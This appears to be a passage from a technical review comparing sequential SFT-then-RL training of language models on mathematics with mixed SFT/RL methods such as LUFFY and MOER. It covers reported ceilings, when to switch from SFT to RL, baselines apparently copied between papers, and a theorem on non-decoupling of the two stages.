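So the mixed methods didn't perform poorly for lack of traces. The S1K traces are longer, averaging 9,884 tokens against a maximum of 8,192 for the mixed methods, and their quality may have helped. Even so, a student model that can learn this much from 1,000 traces should learn more from 37,000 than LUFFY's did.

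How much SFT adds to RL depends more on the amount of data. In a later set of runs, Ding and colleagues used an improved RL algorithm and 62,000 questions, which raised the ceiling of RL alone from 74.3 to 77.3. SFT on the 1,000 traces before RL gave no improvement over RL alone, with a ceiling of 77.0 at best. The best ceiling was 79.7 with 102,000 randomly chosen traces and 84.0 with 889,000. At 102,000 traces, choosing hard questions raised the ceiling to 82.8, while choosing easy ones lowered it to 78.8.

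The mixed methods were tested without the improved RL algorithm or the new questions, which together raised the ceiling of RL alone by 3.0 points. These changes might have raised the mixed methods' ceilings too, though a gain of that size wouldn't have closed the 4.2-point gap between LUFFY and SFT. Limozin and colleagues' comparison is cleaner in this respect because every method used the same 46,000 traces, and SFT-then-RL still performed better. The two studies have different weaknesses, so their agreement makes the ranking fairly secure for small models and mathematics.

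### When SFT should stop

Running SFT before RL also requires choosing when to switch. Ding and colleagues chose this point by measuring the SFT loss on 199 held-out traces. They recommend switching once this loss is within 2% of its lowest value and before it has risen by 10%.

With 889,000 traces, the highest ceiling, 84.0, came after 698 exaFLOPs of SFT. The paper compares this with a ceiling of 80.7 after 70 exaFLOPs and concludes that switching to RL early is always worse. But the pattern looks weaker in its table, where the earliest switch, after 35 exaFLOPs, had a ceiling of 82.5. That is only 1.5 points below the highest, with a twentieth of the SFT compute, and the fits aren't precise enough to make much of a difference that small.

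A later test with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model used 55,000 traces, close to the number in the shared test bed, and reported the scores the runs actually reached. RL alone scored 74.5, compared with 78.8 for an early switch from SFT to RL and 79.8 for a late one. Most of the gain again came from having an SFT stage at all.

Too much SFT makes later RL less effective. When Ding and colleagues kept training on the easy traces long after the held-out loss had started to rise, RL could add much less and the ceiling fell quickly. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) reports that the parameters of such an overtrained model have moved far from their starting values and that almost all its probability is on a few tokens. During RL, its gradients are larger than those of a moderately trained model, but its parameters move less and its reward improves less.

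This helps reconcile the good results for SFT-then-RL with two earlier experiments, one by Dong and colleagues and one in the PrefixRL paper, in which SFT harmed later RL. Those experiments started from finished or previously fine-tuned models, and PrefixRL's SFT stage used only about 1,000 traces. Limozin and Ding trained base models on tens or hundreds of thousands of traces. The two-stage order works well when SFT has enough data and stops in time, conditions that a weak baseline may not meet.

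### The baseline in a later mixed method

*MOER* appeared in October 2026, six months after the correction, and uses the same student and traces as Limozin and colleagues. It reports 44.1 for SFT and 48.2 for SFT-then-RL, compared with the corrected 52.2 and 57.0. It gives no settings for its SFT runs and does not cite or address the correction.

The numbers are almost certainly not new, since Yan and colleagues reported the same two averages in 2025. Their mathematics averages for RL alone and for the sum of the two losses also match those in *MOER* exactly, as do their averages for RL alone and SFT-then-RL on the general tests. Separate training runs wouldn't agree to a tenth of a point so many times. *MOER* reports reproducing all the mixed baselines but doesn't say this about the basic ones. A score from the faulty software thus seems to have been carried over from LUFFY's paper into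 Prefix-RFT's and then into *MOER*.

Against the corrected baselines, MOER's lead disappears. Its mathematics average of 49.1 is 7.9 points below SFT-then-RL and 3.1 below SFT alone. On the general tests, it had seemed to lead by 14 points, but its score of 59.0 is slightly below the corrected 59.9. The researchers attribute the low general score of SFT-then-RL to overfitting during SFT, but the corrected result makes this explanation doubtful.

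In further tests on smaller, larger and more general Qwen models and on programming, MOER usually did better than LUFFY, for example scoring 38.3% to LUFFY's 33.8% on LiveCodeBench. None of these tests includes SFT-then-RL, so they show progress among mixed methods but not an advantage over that simpler order.

One result does suggest that mixed training preserves some variety in solutions that SFT loses. The test measured how many AIME 2025 problems each student solved at least once in a given number of attempts. SFT was slightly ahead with up to 16 attempts, but with 256, MOER solved 66.7% and SFT 60.5%. LUFFY did about as well as MOER. However, the exam has only 30 questions, so the difference is about two problems. The SFT model may also be the weakened one, and this measure was not reported for SFT-then-RL.

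### The claim that SFT and RL cannot be separated

There is also a theoretical argument for joint training. In *On the Non-decoupling of Supervised Fine-tuning and Reinforcement Learning in Post-training*, Niu, Bai and colleagues (2026) set out to prove that, whether SFT or RL comes first, the second stage undoes part of the first. They conclude that developers should treat the two as one joint optimisation problem.

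For SFT followed by RL, they assume that SFT has matched the distribution of the training traces perfectly. They also assume that RL includes a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the SFT model. The best possible result of RL then has a known form:

$$p_{\text{RL}}(y\mid x)=\frac{p_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where r is the reward for response y and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Putting this into the SFT loss shows that RL changes the loss by

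$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\log Z(x)-\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\text{SFT}}}[r(x,y)]\Big]$$

which can't be negative. The algebra is right, but the result is less worrying than it sounds. A model that has reached the minimum of one loss can't move anywhere without that loss staying the same or going up.

A student with a higher SFT loss can also give better answers. Suppose half the training traces for a question are correct, so the SFT student is right half the time. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and β is 0.5, the formula gives a student that is right 88% of the time. Its SFT loss is 0.43 higher because it reproduces the wrong traces less often.

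If a checker has removed all the wrong traces, as in the shared test bed, the theorem predicts no conflict between SFT and RL. A student that matches the remaining traces perfectly always earns the full reward, so RL has nothing to change and the SFT loss stays the same. Real students don't match their data perfectly, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

Niu and colleagues argue that SFT after RL lowers the reward that RL achieved. Their proof assumes that any move away from the RL model lowers reward in proportion to the size of the move. This isn't true in general, because SFT could switch a model from one correct way of calculating 17 × 24 to another without lowering reward.

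Niu and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, to judge whether English sentences are grammatical. When RL followed SFT, the SFT loss rose immediately and ended above the original model's. When SFT followed RL, accuracy fell to about 67%, below the original model's 69%. Each answer is essentially one label, so errors can't build up over a long response. The researchers also didn't train any joint method, which would have to balance the same two objectives. The results are a reason to retest a model after each stage, but they don't show that mixing SFT and RL is better than running them in sequence.

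Little comparable evidence comes from outside text-based mathematics. *The Synergy Dilemma of Long-CoT SFT and RL* covers models that reason about images. SFT on long traces improved performance on difficult questions but worsened it on simple ones and made answers wordier, while RL encouraged shorter answers and generalised better. The study compared combining SFT and RL in two separate stages, in alternating stages and progressively. Niu and colleagues report that it found no synergy in any of these combinations.

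### No direct measurement of the mismatch

None of these comparisons measured exposure mismatch before and after mixed training, and neither did the papers that introduced the mixed methods. One could measure it directly with a metric such as excess accumulated error, which compares the student's errors on its own prefixes with its errors on the teacher's, by computing it for the same student before and after training.

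*MOER* comes closest. It plots the student's success rate during training both when the student writes the whole response and when it continues a prefix of R1's reasoning. The continuations succeed more often throughout, but the gap narrows. *MOER* interprets this as a sign that the student absorbs what the prefix had been providing. But the prefix also gets shorter during training and so helps less, which would narrow the gap even if the student learned nothing. Testing checkpoints from throughout training with prefixes of one fixed length would separate the two effects.

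Ding and colleagues' held-out loss gives indirect evidence that the mismatch is not a dominant problem. The loss was teacher-forced and measured entirely on R1's prefixes, yet it predicted how well students would do when generating their own text. Across five training sets of different sizes, its lowest value had a correlation of −0.94 with the highest ceiling after RL. The prediction should have been poorer if students with similar teacher-forced losses differed greatly in how they handled their own text. But five points are few, and a larger training set could lower the loss and raise the ceiling for separate reasons. The RL stage may also have repaired some of the mismatch before the final measurement.

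The long responses after SFT in Limozin and colleagues' runs may not be evidence of exposure mismatch. R1's training traces average about 4,200 tokens. After SFT, the Qwen student averaged about 5,000 on the same questions, and RL then reduced this to about 3,700. DASD's and CHORD's students also wrote too much after SFT, but in Limozin and colleagues' runs the excess could come entirely from failed attempts. If the 80% of responses that were correct averaged 4,200 tokens, like R1's, and the other 20% ran to the limit of 8,192, the overall average would be almost exactly 5,000. The average also can't show whether the failures came from unfamiliar prefixes or from questions that were too hard.
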